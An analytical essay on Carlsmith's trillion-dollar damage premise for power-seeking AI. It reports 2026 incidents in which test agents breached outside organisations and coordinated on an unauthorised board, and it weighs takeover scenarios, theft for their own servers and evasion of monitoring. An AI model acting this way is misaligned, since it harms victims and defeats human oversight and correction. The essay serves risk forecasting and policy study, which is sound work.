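The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, also uses grades. Its *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as models diverging so far from their authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. The scale in its *AI Loss of Control Risk* ends at level 5, where corrective measures are ineffective and there is harm at scale to people, the economy and national security, so level 5 combines a measure of power with a measure of damage. The institute also expects loss of control to emerge gradually, with models exerting influence across society and the economy. If so, a scale whose top level requires large harm could miss the quiet cases, as the trillion-dollar threshold does.

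Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, proposed a larger change. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions they are confident they can win from. Besides asking whether a catastrophe occurs, he would ask how likely humanity is to reach a stable state in which nobody will deploy AI systems that disempower humans. A world full of misaligned systems waiting to act would not be in such a state, even if they had caused no damage. Carlsmith agreed that such a state is important, but thought that focusing on "win states" more broadly would bring in too many factors outside his report, such as misuse of AI and unrelated existential risks. Lifland's question is useful for planning, but it would be even harder to answer than who controls what.

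All of these measures are harder to apply than damage. The best option is probably to keep the trillion-dollar damage threshold but also count the fourth premise as true if misaligned systems hold a trillion dollars' worth of resources that humans have tried and failed to take back. This would include the shared-power cases, and the secret companies once someone had discovered them. It would still miss undiscovered systems, but no observable measure could include those.

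### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from two leading developers broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to their tests. These incidents are far below any threshold proposed for the fourth premise, but they show what each measure would record.

The largest was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents had probably been responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026). The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning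 and collaboration...*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious code from one model ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

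All of this is close to zero when measured by damage. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (September 2026). If the attack had destroyed the company, the loss would have been about 1% of Carlsmith's threshold in today's money. Its users would have had losses too, but those would have had to be enormous for the total to reach the threshold.

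The incidents also barely register on a measure of resources, since access to some computers for a few days is a tiny share of the world's wealth or computing power. Correction is a more informative measure, because although it worked, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents, and by then the victim had already gone public. Investigators could record that delay and the number of agents involved for every incident and see whether the figures were getting better or worse, while a damage total would stay near zero in either case.

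Whether the attack on Hugging Face was misaligned power-seeking is debatable. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. Breaking into another company's systems to do this gave them access nobody meant them to have, which fits Carlsmith's definition. But the agents were doing a hacking exercise, so some of their behaviour was what the exercise required, aimed at the wrong target. This makes the attack weaker evidence about how the same models would behave in ordinary use.

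The fourth premise also refers to deployed systems, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the models that breached the three organisations were being tested. Carlsmith's category of unintentional deployment may cover them. If it does, damage from a developer's internal tests can count toward the trillion dollars, along with damage from its products, and anyone estimating the fourth premise has to consider how well laboratories contain unreleased models.

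## The case against an intermediate step

Measuring power or correction instead of damage would still leave a stage between the deployment of misaligned systems and human disempowerment. Some critics make two objections to this stage, either of which could be right without the other. They doubt that it is real, because they think an AI failure big enough to cross Carlsmith's threshold would almost always lead to human disempowerment, so the fourth premise would rarely be true without the fifth. They also think that giving the stage its own probability makes the final estimate too low.

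### Soares's narrow band

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risk of AI takeover, makes both complaints in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with Carlsmith's replies between his paragraphs. His case against the stage itself has roughly five steps:

1. The AI systems that matter most are those that could defeat everyone else outright. An AI that makes a lot of money on the stock market is a far smaller problem than one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon.
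2. To reach that position, a system mainly needs to think very well. With an internet connection, it can get money anonymously and hire people it never meets to do physical work, such as making RNA.
3. The results of thinking can jump as its quality improves. Soares expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours from six-year-olds.
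4. AI developers may therefore pass the dangerous level very quickly. After a long time getting from the abilities of a rat to those of a monkey, they might go straight past it in a weekend.
5. So few systems will ever be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone.

Soares admits that his comparison with children is poor. He also says a trillion dollars is not that much these days and offers to use ten trillion instead.

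Carlsmith was sympathetic, and replied that he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise to link a trillion dollars of damage more closely to full disempowerment. This fits his later remark that his numbers for premises two to five had gone up. But he was unsure about the third step. There is a sharp line between a machine that flies and one that doesn't, yet the first powered aeroplanes in 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, and crossing the Atlantic took years of further improvement.

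The two also discussed microscopic machines, which Soares thinks a very capable AI could design and use to kill everyone. He argued that a design 90% of the way to working would not have 90% of the impact, but conceded that getting that far would let somebody do a lot of impressive things. This weakens his conclusion, since a system that can do impressive things with advanced biology might well be able to do a trillion dollars of damage. The argument therefore depends mostly on the speed in the fourth step. If systems take years to go from impressive to unstoppable, there is plenty of time for large failures that people survive.

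The case against an intermediate step also depends on what a system can do with its intelligence. Carlsmith finds takeover harder to imagine if an AI has to rely on persuasion, economic output or conventional weapons, without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Such a takeover would probably be slower and give people more chances to interrupt it. Soares thinks the more exotic methods are easily enough to support his case.

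Another difficulty is that Soares replaces Carlsmith's APS systems with his own concept of a dangerous AI, one capable of long and deep chains of thought, and he acknowledges that this may explain some of the disagreement. Carlsmith's concept has a lower bar, and because the fourth premise adds up the damage from all systems, many weaker systems could together cross the threshold even if no single system spent long inside Soares's narrow band.

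### Whether people would respond

Soares also expects that even if large but survivable failures do occur, people will not act on the warning. His example is Covid-19, which he calls a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He predicted that governments would still not ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful in order to study them. If governments cannot stop work with doubtful benefits and only a few academic supporters, he sees little hope that they will restrain a profitable AI industry. Developers could also easily blame the failure on the system being too stupid and build a cleverer one.

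Carlsmith found the comparison with gain-of-function research "fairly compelling", but pointed out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, both much smaller disasters than Covid, had provoked strong reactions. He imagined a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a bioweapon before humans regain control by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He could easily imagine this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb one another's large computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough to change minds, but he didn't expect one, because the AI would have to be able to kill 50 million people but not the rest.

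Soares's narrow-band argument is the more important of his two, because his pessimism about governments applies to ordinary warnings and he partly gives it up for very large ones.

### Kokotajlo's route to the same conclusion

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, and Carlsmith included his assessment in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Kokotajlo put the probability of disempowerment after a high-impact failure at 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 40%.

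He expects fast progress, with a median date of 2030 for APS systems, which leaves little time to prepare. He observes that much of the optimism about AI risk depends on expecting warning shots, or tends to accompany that expectation, and that the world could fail to get suitable ones in many ways. For instance, systems might behave well until they were strong enough to win, or investigators might mistake power-seeking for an ordinary malfunction. He also doubts that societies would respond adequately to the warnings they did get.

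If the fourth premise is true and misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then either there were no useful warnings and people are unprepared, or there were warnings and people failed to act on them. In both cases, a forecaster should expect less of humanity than they did before the failure.

The argument is weak because a trillion-dollar failure would itself be a warning, and a much stronger one than any before it. Governments that ignored a hundred thefts might still respond to a wrecked banking system. Kokotajlo's conclusion follows only if the systems responsible are already too strong to stop, or if governments would fail even then. It requires progress fast enough that people have no time to recover from the first very large failure, though not a jump in capabilities over a weekend.

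By contrast, Aschenbrenner (2021) argues in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that correcting AI failures is relatively easy unless an AI improves itself explosively or many systems keep up a coordinated deception for a long time. He expects this because many powerful actors would be competing, and defenders would have better cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems. If he is right, most AI failures that reach the threshold will get no worse, and an estimate without the intermediate step would omit the main reason for hope.

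Carlsmith's position is between these two. He argues that gradual progress gives people time to learn from each failure and change how they build and use AI. He points out that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have largely avoided cloning humans. But if AI systems increasingly automate AI research, progress could become much faster, and a lead of a few months would then give a much larger advantage in capability. Gradual progress may not be enough either, because safe methods may cost more or produce less capable systems (an "alignment tax"), which would handicap people trying to use safe AI to stop unsafe AI.

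His 40% can be read as an average over fast and slow worlds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a failure above the threshold leads to disempowerment 95% of the time if progress is sudden and 26% of the time if it is gradual. Someone who gives sudden progress a one-in-five chance gets

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.26 ≈ 0.40

With a four-in-five chance of sudden progress, the answer is about 0.81. People can therefore agree on what would happen in each kind of world and still disagree widely about the fifth premise.

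### The multiple stage fallacy

The complaint about estimation would apply even if there were many large but survivable failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for making almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win, into six stages and gave him about an even chance at each, for an overall estimate of roughly 2%.

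The arithmetic is correct, but people tend to use the wrong numbers. They don't raise the odds of later stages enough to reflect success at the earlier ones. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, and should get better than even odds at the fifth. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they forget that the event might happen without passing through every stage.

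If each of *n* stages has a 50% probability, their product is 1 in 2^*n*, or 12.5% for three stages and 1.6% for six. Soares points out that Carlsmith's 5% is between these figures and worries that it mostly reflects the number of stages. The 5% figure is weak evidence for this by itself, since good estimates could also multiply to 5%.

A better way to see the problem is to look at the damage step alone. Let *H* be a high-impact failure and *D* be disempowerment, and assume that the first three premises are true. If disempowerment always involves a high-impact failure, then

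P(*D*) = P(*H*) × P(*D* given *H*)

An extra step therefore cannot change the true probability of disempowerment, but it can change someone's estimate. A forecaster who thinks *D* is 60% likely and *H* is 65% likely has to put P(*D* given *H*) at about 92%. If that feels overconfident and she writes 75%, her estimate of *D* falls to 49%, though she has learned nothing new about AI. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's collection of reviews gave an extreme example, in which someone keeps adding conditions such as the universe not having destroyed itself through a rare quantum event. If that person, out of modesty, put each condition at only 99%, ten of them would cut the total by about a tenth.

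Some reviewers of Carlsmith's report got lower estimates by multiplying several probabilities than by using fewer steps or judging the risk as a whole. Soares got 77% using three premises and 69% using six. Splitting the path from deployment to catastrophe into three steps lowered his probability for that part from 95% to 90%. Ben Garfinkel's six probabilities multiplied to 0.4%, but he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent, and he was open to the idea that the long chain had biased him downward. Kokotajlo's multiplied to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland warns that the way Carlsmith divides up the risk may push everyone who uses it towards low estimates.

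These gaps don't measure only the fallacy, because an overall estimate may include catastrophes that don't fit the premises, and a first guess can be less accurate than a product. Still, all three gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky's argument predicts.

### Carlsmith's replies and his shorter argument

Carlsmith lists the same three biases in his report. His main reply is that using fewer steps can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to happen. He gives Soares the example of a prediction that on next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating the probability of that should break it into parts. Whether to split an argument depends on how many separate things it requires, and Carlsmith thinks choosing the right divisions takes judgement.

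Carlsmith accepts that some underlying cause may link the steps, and he suggests making that cause a premise. For Trump, the cause might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith suggests very fast progress, general incompetence in how societies respond, or the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. But he does not expect a single cause to link all the steps, because he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and how soon AI arrives.

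The table compares the three-premise cross-check in the appendix to Carlsmith's report with his original six premises, grouped to match.

| Stage | Three premises | Six premises, grouped |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 35% | 32% (premises 2 and 3) |
| Deployed systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 25% (premises 4 to 6) |
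| Product | 4.6% | 5.1% |

If the damage step had made Carlsmith's estimate too low, removing it should have raised the figure in the third row, but the figure fell slightly. This is some evidence that he did not commit the fallacy there, but the test is not independent, because he tried to keep his answers consistent.

The appendix also has versions of the argument that estimate the chance of a good outcome. In the short one, Carlsmith gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible, a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build if APS systems are feasible, and an 80% chance of no catastrophic disempowerment if neither is true. He puts the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe at about 95%. He meant this framing to help readers who think it virtuous to give low probabilities to any claim.

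Soares replied that this does not answer his objection. In this argument humanity is safe if any one of the three hopes comes true, so giving each a 50% chance makes the probability of survival seven in eight. He suggested an argument in which survival requires several things at once: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three, since a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Carlsmith's objection is sound, but it applies equally to any step in his own argument that a catastrophe could skip.

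### Leaving out the figure or the whole step

In the abstract of his report, Carlsmith keeps the fourth step but omits the trillion-dollar threshold, saying only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans "in high-impact ways". Thorstad omits the whole step in his one-sentence summary of the argument, in which AI agents with many different goals seek power, thereby disempowering humanity and causing an existential catastrophe.

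Removing only the figure has some advantages. Nobody has to decide whether the cost of a government ban counts as damage, economic growth does not make the threshold easier to reach, and a system that quietly gains control of an industry can qualify. A number also adds little when explaining the argument or when asking, as Thorstad does, whether AI systems would seek power.

For a forecast, though, removing only the figure is the worst option. People may still estimate the extra step badly, and they no longer have a shared definition of it. Two people who expect exactly the same future may give the step probabilities of 95% and 30% because one takes "high-impact" to mean a billion dollars in damage and the other takes it to mean the fall of a government.

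Dropping the whole step avoids this and the unnecessary multiplication. But a forecaster who says that deployed systems have a 20% chance of disempowering humanity could mean very different things. She may think a huge failure is 25% likely and people would contain one in five. Or she may think a huge failure is 80% likely and people would contain three out of four. In the first case, keeping dangerous systems from being deployed matters most. In the second, emergency measures such as the ability to shut down large numbers of computers matter much more.

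Dropping the step would not resolve the disagreement either. With no threshold involved, Carlsmith gives the merged last stage 20% and Soares gives it 95%. They disagree about the speed of AI progress and the competence of institutions, so their estimates would be far apart however the argument was divided. Neel Nanda, another reviewer, wanted an additional step so that people would have to estimate warning shots separately.

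The safest approach is to estimate the probability that deployment leads to disempowerment twice, first directly and then with the damage step, and compare the answers. When Good Judgment, a forecasting company, surveyed 21 superforecasters about Carlsmith's report, it similarly asked whether the product of their probabilities differed much from the figure they would have given directly, and in which direction. A forecaster who finds a large gap has reason to reconsider both numbers, starting with whether she really imagined a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage when she estimated what would happen next.

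## Adding up harm from many AI systems

Carlsmith counts the damage that deployed systems cause collectively, so a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI would make his fourth premise true whether it came from a sudden banking collapse or from forty years of small thefts that the police never managed to stop. He writes that developers will want to avoid failures costing trillions of dollars "in combination", and in the fifth premise he asks whether the power-seeking grows "in aggregate" until humans have lost power.

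### Catastrophe without a single culprit

Discussions of AI risk sometimes assume that one misaligned agent comes to dominate the world, which Nick Bostrom calls a unipolar scenario. Carlsmith thinks the risk also includes multipolar scenarios, in which many systems with similar abilities compete and cooperate, and humans lose power because they have no real part in what happens. He considers the human position tenuous if nearly all the most capable APS systems seek power in misaligned ways and those systems also drive most of the world's scientific and economic growth. No single system would have to cause a catastrophe. If 5,000 systems each did $300 million of damage, the total would be $1.5 trillion, but a threshold applied to each system separately would miss all of them unless it were very low.

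Carlsmith also explains why developers might let this happen despite having good reasons to avoid disasters. One more deployment usually adds little to the total risk, and most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a company can earn $5 million by deploying a system that has a 1% chance of stealing $1 billion from strangers. The expected harm is $10 million, twice the profit, but there is a 99% chance that nothing is stolen. If 100,000 companies make the same choice, the expected harm totals $1 trillion.

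He compares this with carbon emissions, but notes that emitters rarely suffer much from their own emissions, whereas the people who deploy a dangerous AI system might be among its victims. He also points out that drug companies compete hard to be first without racing to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and the market stop them. Small risks could plausibly add up, but whether they do depends on how well such restraints work for AI.

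*What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes a catastrophe that nobody coordinates. Christiano expects that machine learning can produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence. Training favours whatever performs well, and performing well helps an influence-seeking system keep its position. Many such systems could end up running parts of the economy. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then cause a few of them to fail openly. Their failures would disrupt the conditions in which other systems had been behaving well, and those would fail too, until people could no longer repair the damage.

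Christiano also describes a slower decline, in which AI systems get better at producing what people can measure, at the expense of what they care about. Little of that harm would count towards the fourth premise, because it doesn't have to involve any system seeking power. The breakdown would count, and it shows that uncoordinated systems can cause sudden harm when they react to the same shock.

### Equal totals, different prospects of correction

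Total damage leaves out how the harm was distributed, which strongly affects whether humans can still correct the systems. The table compares three ways of reaching a trillion dollars in damage between 2021 and 2070.

| Pattern | How often, at an even rate | Who would notice | Chances to respond before the total reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure costing $1 trillion | Once | Everyone | None, unless smaller warnings came first |
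| 1,000 failures costing $1 billion each | Every 18 days | Governments, the press, insurers | 999 |
| 1 million failures costing $1 million each | 56 a day | Mainly the victims and their insurers | Plenty, but with little pressure to use them |

After a single AI system causes a trillion dollars in damage, the remaining danger depends on whether that system is still running. If its owner has shut it down, the damage serves as a warning and goes no further. If the system still controls what it seized, human disempowerment could be close, and people would have had no practice at stopping a system like it. Investigators would at least have only one system to investigate, and they would have enormous political support.

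The billion-dollar failures reflect worst on institutions. Each would be front-page news, and after the first few, legislators would hold hearings and insurers would raise their prices. If the failures still continued at about 20 a year for decades, people would be shutting down individual systems without changing whatever produced them.

The million-dollar failures are harder to interpret. Companies might treat them as a cost of doing business, as banks do with card fraud. The losses would then continue because companies tolerated them, which is poor evidence about whether people could stop them. This pattern is probably the furthest from disempowerment, unless the AI systems keep the money. In that case, a million thefts of $1 million each would give misaligned AI $1 trillion, and nobody would have intervened because each theft was small.

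If the million thefts all happened in one week, nobody could respond to them separately, and the result would be more like a single enormous failure than like fraud. Reports of total harm should therefore also give the number of incidents, the size of the largest and how quickly they occurred.

### Twenty billion dollars a year

Carlsmith sets no time limit on the damage except 2070. Read literally, the premise requires an average of

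$1 trillion ÷ 49 years ≈ $20 billion a year

in 2021 dollars. That is about 0.02% of world output in 2021, and roughly two fifths of the average yearly cost of the US weather disasters on NOAA's list.

For comparison, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, recorded losses of $16.6 billion for 2024, or about $14 billion in 2021 dollars. The true cost of cybercrime is higher, because many victims never report it and most of the reports come from Americans. If misaligned AI systems caused $14 billion of damage every year from 2021 to 2070, the total would be about $700 billion, or 70% of the threshold. Americans already live with annual losses on this scale, and few people would say these losses show that humans are starting to lose control.

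Misaligned AI has done almost no damage so far, so damage would have to average nearly $23 billion a year over the remaining 44 years to reach the threshold. If APS systems arrive only in 2050, the required average is $50 billion a year. These rates are still modest, particularly if AI has made the world much richer by then.

If AI systems stole $20 billion a year for half a century, it would show that developers kept deploying such systems and that nobody had found a lasting remedy. But it would be a much weaker sign than Carlsmith seems to have in mind. He calls failures on this scale "major mistakes" and says things would look dire once the damage was this large, and neither description fits a persistent nuisance.

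Whether the damage is growing matters more than its average. If damage starts at $1 billion a year and doubles every year, the running total after *n* years, in billions, is 2^*n* − 1, which passes $1 trillion in the tenth year. Steady losses of $20 billion a year take 50 years to reach $1 trillion. In the year after each total reaches $1 trillion, the steady case adds another $20 billion and the doubling case adds about another $1 trillion.

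One way to separate these worlds is to count only damage within a limited period, such as any ten consecutive years. The threshold would then require an average of $100 billion a year, about seven times the losses the FBI recorded for 2024. Steady low-level theft would no longer cross it, but a sustained campaign would. This changes the premise rather than interpreting it, since Carlsmith's only deadline is "by 2070". The change seems worthwhile for anyone who wants the fourth premise to identify failures of correction.

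### Choices that the premise leaves open

The premise specifies that damage from different systems is added together, that it is measured in 2021 dollars, and that only damage from misaligned power-seeking by deployed systems counts. It leaves other accounting choices open, and these can determine whether the threshold is met.

As an invented example, suppose that over ten years misaligned AI systems steal $500 billion, do $300 billion of damage to property and businesses, and force their victims to spend $250 billion removing them. Companies also spend $400 billion on extra security. Human criminals steal $200 billion less than they would have, because they now compete with the AI systems. Meanwhile, well-behaved AI systems add $5 trillion to the world's output.

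| Accounting rule | Total | Above $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|
| Count every cost | $1.45 trillion | Yes |
| Leave out the extra security | $1.05 trillion | Yes |
| Leave out the extra security, and subtract the thefts that humans would have committed | $0.85 trillion | No |
| Leave out the extra security and all theft | $0.55 trillion | No |
| Count every cost, then subtract the benefits of AI | Less than zero | No |

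The last rule, which subtracts AI's benefits from its harms, is the easiest to reject. "Damage" normally means gross harm, so a plane crash does damage even though air travel is useful. Subtracting benefits would also make the fourth premise almost impossible to satisfy in a world where AI is very productive, which is where people would be most tempted to deploy risky systems. Net benefit is the right measure of whether building AI was worthwhile, but the fourth premise is about whether people have kept control of it.

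A damage threshold for a single disaster sensibly leaves out the cost of precautions that people take afterwards, and the same rule works for many systems. But the cost of fighting the systems should count. If engineers shut down a data centre to remove an AI that has taken it over, the lost business should count because it results directly from the power-seeking, while a new security system that the company buys the following year should not. When incidents happen every day, these costs are hard to separate because the same security team removes current intruders and guards against future ones. One could estimate what the team would have cost if no intrusion had happened that year, and count only the excess.

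**Theft.** Money stolen by an AI that no human controls should count in full, as it does in a single disaster, but with many systems the same money could be counted more than once. Carlsmith notes that misaligned systems would compete with one another as well as with humans. If one system steals $100 million from a bank and another then steals it from the first system, humans have still lost only $100 million. A bank's loss and its insurer's payment are also the same loss. Stolen money should count even if a system returns it to humans by paying them for work, because it has then bought the system something it was never meant to have.

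The better rule for the fourth premise is to count thefts by AI in full, without subtracting the $200 billion that human criminals would have stolen anyway. Subtracting it makes sense for measuring how much worse off the victims are, but the argument is about power. If the money goes to AI systems instead of human thieves, that is worse for human control, even though the victims lose no more.

A different problem arises when several systems cause the same harm. Imagine that two systems attack a power grid at the same moment, causing a blackout that costs $100 billion, and that either attack would have been enough. Without the first system, the blackout would still have happened, so its contribution appears to be zero. The same is true of the other, and the two contributions add up to nothing. If instead both attacks were necessary, removing either would have prevented the whole blackout.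 Each then appears to have contributed $100 billion, and the sum is $200 billion. The way out is to compare the actual world with one in which *none* of the misaligned power-seeking happened:

collective damage = losses with all of it − losses with none of it

This gives $100 billion in both cases. The word "collectively" in the premise fits this method better than it fits adding up separate estimates for each system.

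The total excludes harm that people cause on purpose with obedient AI, but some cases will be mixed. If a gang tells an agent to steal $1 million from a company, and the agent steals $10 million and hides the other $9 million to pay for its own servers, the natural rule is to count $9 million. Carlsmith thinks a misaligned system might also pay people to do illegal work. Everything they did on its instructions would count.

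Applying these rules means finding out why each system acted as it did. Investigators can do that for one large attack, as METR tried to do after the attack on Hugging Face, but not for 56 small thefts a day. They could instead investigate a random sample of incidents to estimate what share of the losses came from misaligned objectives, giving extra attention to the largest cases because they contribute most to the total. The estimate would be rough, so a forecasting question that depended on it would need a wide margin around the trillion-dollar threshold.

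### Copies of one model

The incidents being added together may not be independent. Carlsmith observes that the safety of different AI systems can be correlated even if their developers never coordinate, for instance because the developers all find alignment hard for the same reasons. The correlation is much stronger if thousands of agents are copies of one model.

Suppose 1,000 agents are deployed, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing slightly more than $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is about $10 billion a year whether or not the agents are related, but the risk of reaching the threshold depends heavily on whether they are.

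- If the agents fail independently, about ten of them fail each year. By 2070 the total will be close to $490 billion, and it will almost never be anywhere near a trillion.
- If they are copies with the same flaw and always fail together, nothing happens in most years. But every year there is a 1% chance that all of them fail at once and do a trillion dollars of damage. The chance that this happens at least once in 49 years is 1 − 0.99^49, or about 39%.

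Real systems would fall somewhere between these extremes, and both calculations assume that nobody repairs anything for half a century. Still, to estimate the probability of the fourth premise, a forecaster needs not only an estimate of average yearly damage but also some idea of how many different models are in use and whether a problem in one is likely to exist in the others.

Copies can also make correction easier, because a developer who finds a flaw in one agent can fix the model behind all of them. But the fix reaches only the copies the developer controls, not those a system has made of itself on other people's computers. Copies may also coordinate and share information much better than groups of humans do, as Carlsmith points out. A thousand incidents from one model are perhaps best regarded as one warning that people had many chances to notice, while the same number from a hundred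 unrelated models would suggest a general problem with how developers build AI.

### Laws that require a single incident

American lawmakers have taken nearly the opposite approach to adding up harm. The text of California's Senate Bill 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to arise from "a single incident". In that incident, the model must have done at least one of the following:

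- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same figures, three kinds of conduct and single-incident requirement.

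Under either law, a thousand separate thefts of $900 million would not amount to a catastrophic risk, although together they would total $900 billion. But neither law defines "incident". If a flaw in one model led agents at 5,000 companies to steal $300,000 each in the same month, for a total of $1.5 billion, a regulator could count one incident based on the shared cause or 5,000 based on the victims. Correlation between copies of a model therefore matters in law as well as in forecasting.

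The laws settle some questions that Carlsmith leaves open. Theft counts, since "loss of" property is enough. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count, which avoids counting a loss once when the company suffers it and again when investors react. Harm can count even when humans are involved, because a model only has to "materially contribute" to it. The clause about weapons shows that the laws cover people who misuse obedient models as well as models that misbehave.

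They also count deaths separately, which the fourth premise does not. An incident qualifies if it causes either more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a ratio of $20 million a person, nearly three times the $7 million that Cutler and Summers used. An incident that killed 51 people and damaged nothing would meet the threshold, although at $7 million a person the loss would be only about $360 million. Lawmakers seem to have settled on 50 late, because an analysis for the California State Assembly describes a draft of the bill that required more than 100.

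### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI uses two quite different thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with laws such as California's, refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses from a single incident. This is slightly narrower than California's law, which also counts serious injuries. OpenAI adds that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

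Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's system for deciding how to handle dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The definition does not require a single incident, so in principle many smaller harms could add up to that level. But the framework gives priority to risks whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", which makes it a poor fit for small thefts spread over decades. Another of its criteria is that a risk be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the same harm without advanced AI, which amounts to subtracting harm that would have happened anyway.

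| | People | Money | Do separate incidents add up? | What the threshold is for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's fourth premise | No figure | More than $1 trillion | Yes | One step in estimating the risk of takeover |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | No | Deciding which risks developers must assess, disclose and manage |
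| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Deciding which capabilities need special safeguards |

These figures may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI based this decision on what Astra could do with the right tools and access, although the model had not caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That figure only indicates the sort of harm the safeguards are meant to prevent.

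### Why a legal threshold can be much lower

The billion-dollar threshold in the state laws is a thousandth of Carlsmith's, but legislators need a threshold for a different purpose, so the gap doesn't imply that they think his is too high.

A law of this kind is useful only if it applies before the disaster. California's largest developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. A developer also has to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours for an ordinary report. Reportable incidents can involve far less than $1 billion of harm. They include any death or injury from loss of control of a model. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside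 a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Legislators want reports of what Carlsmith calls warning shots, which a law that first required action after a trillion dollars of damage would not provide.

Setting a legal threshold too low also does little harm. If a risk turns out to be harmless, the developer has written some unnecessary documents. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million in California, or 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue a company must exceed to count as a large developer. In New York, the limit rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Heavier obligations would justify a higher threshold. If crossing it required a company to stop training its models, a billion dollars might well be too low.

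A low threshold causes a different problem for the fourth premise. A single billion-dollar theft by an AI system, followed by a quick shutdown, would make the premise true but provide very little evidence that humanity was about to lose power. A trillion-dollar threshold rules that case out.

Requiring the damage to come from a single incident also makes sense in a law, because somebody has to be responsible. Suppose systems from 40 developers together do a trillion dollars of damage, and no developer's share is more than a few per cent. A collective threshold would not show any of them what it should have done differently, and whether a company had broken the law would depend on how its competitors' systems had behaved. New York's act already lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm, and under a collective threshold every developer would make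 that argument.

The drawback is that these laws largely miss the process that worries Carlsmith, in which each developer takes a small risk and the risks add up. A 1% chance of a $900 million theft is not a catastrophic risk under either law, however many companies accept the same chance. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do the same from 2028. But both summaries will mostly omit small thefts that injure nobody. Legislators could close part of the gap by giving the duty to the government instead of companies. For example, they could require regulators to estimate the year's total losses from all misbehaving AI systems, however small each incident, and to review the rules if the total passed $20 billion.

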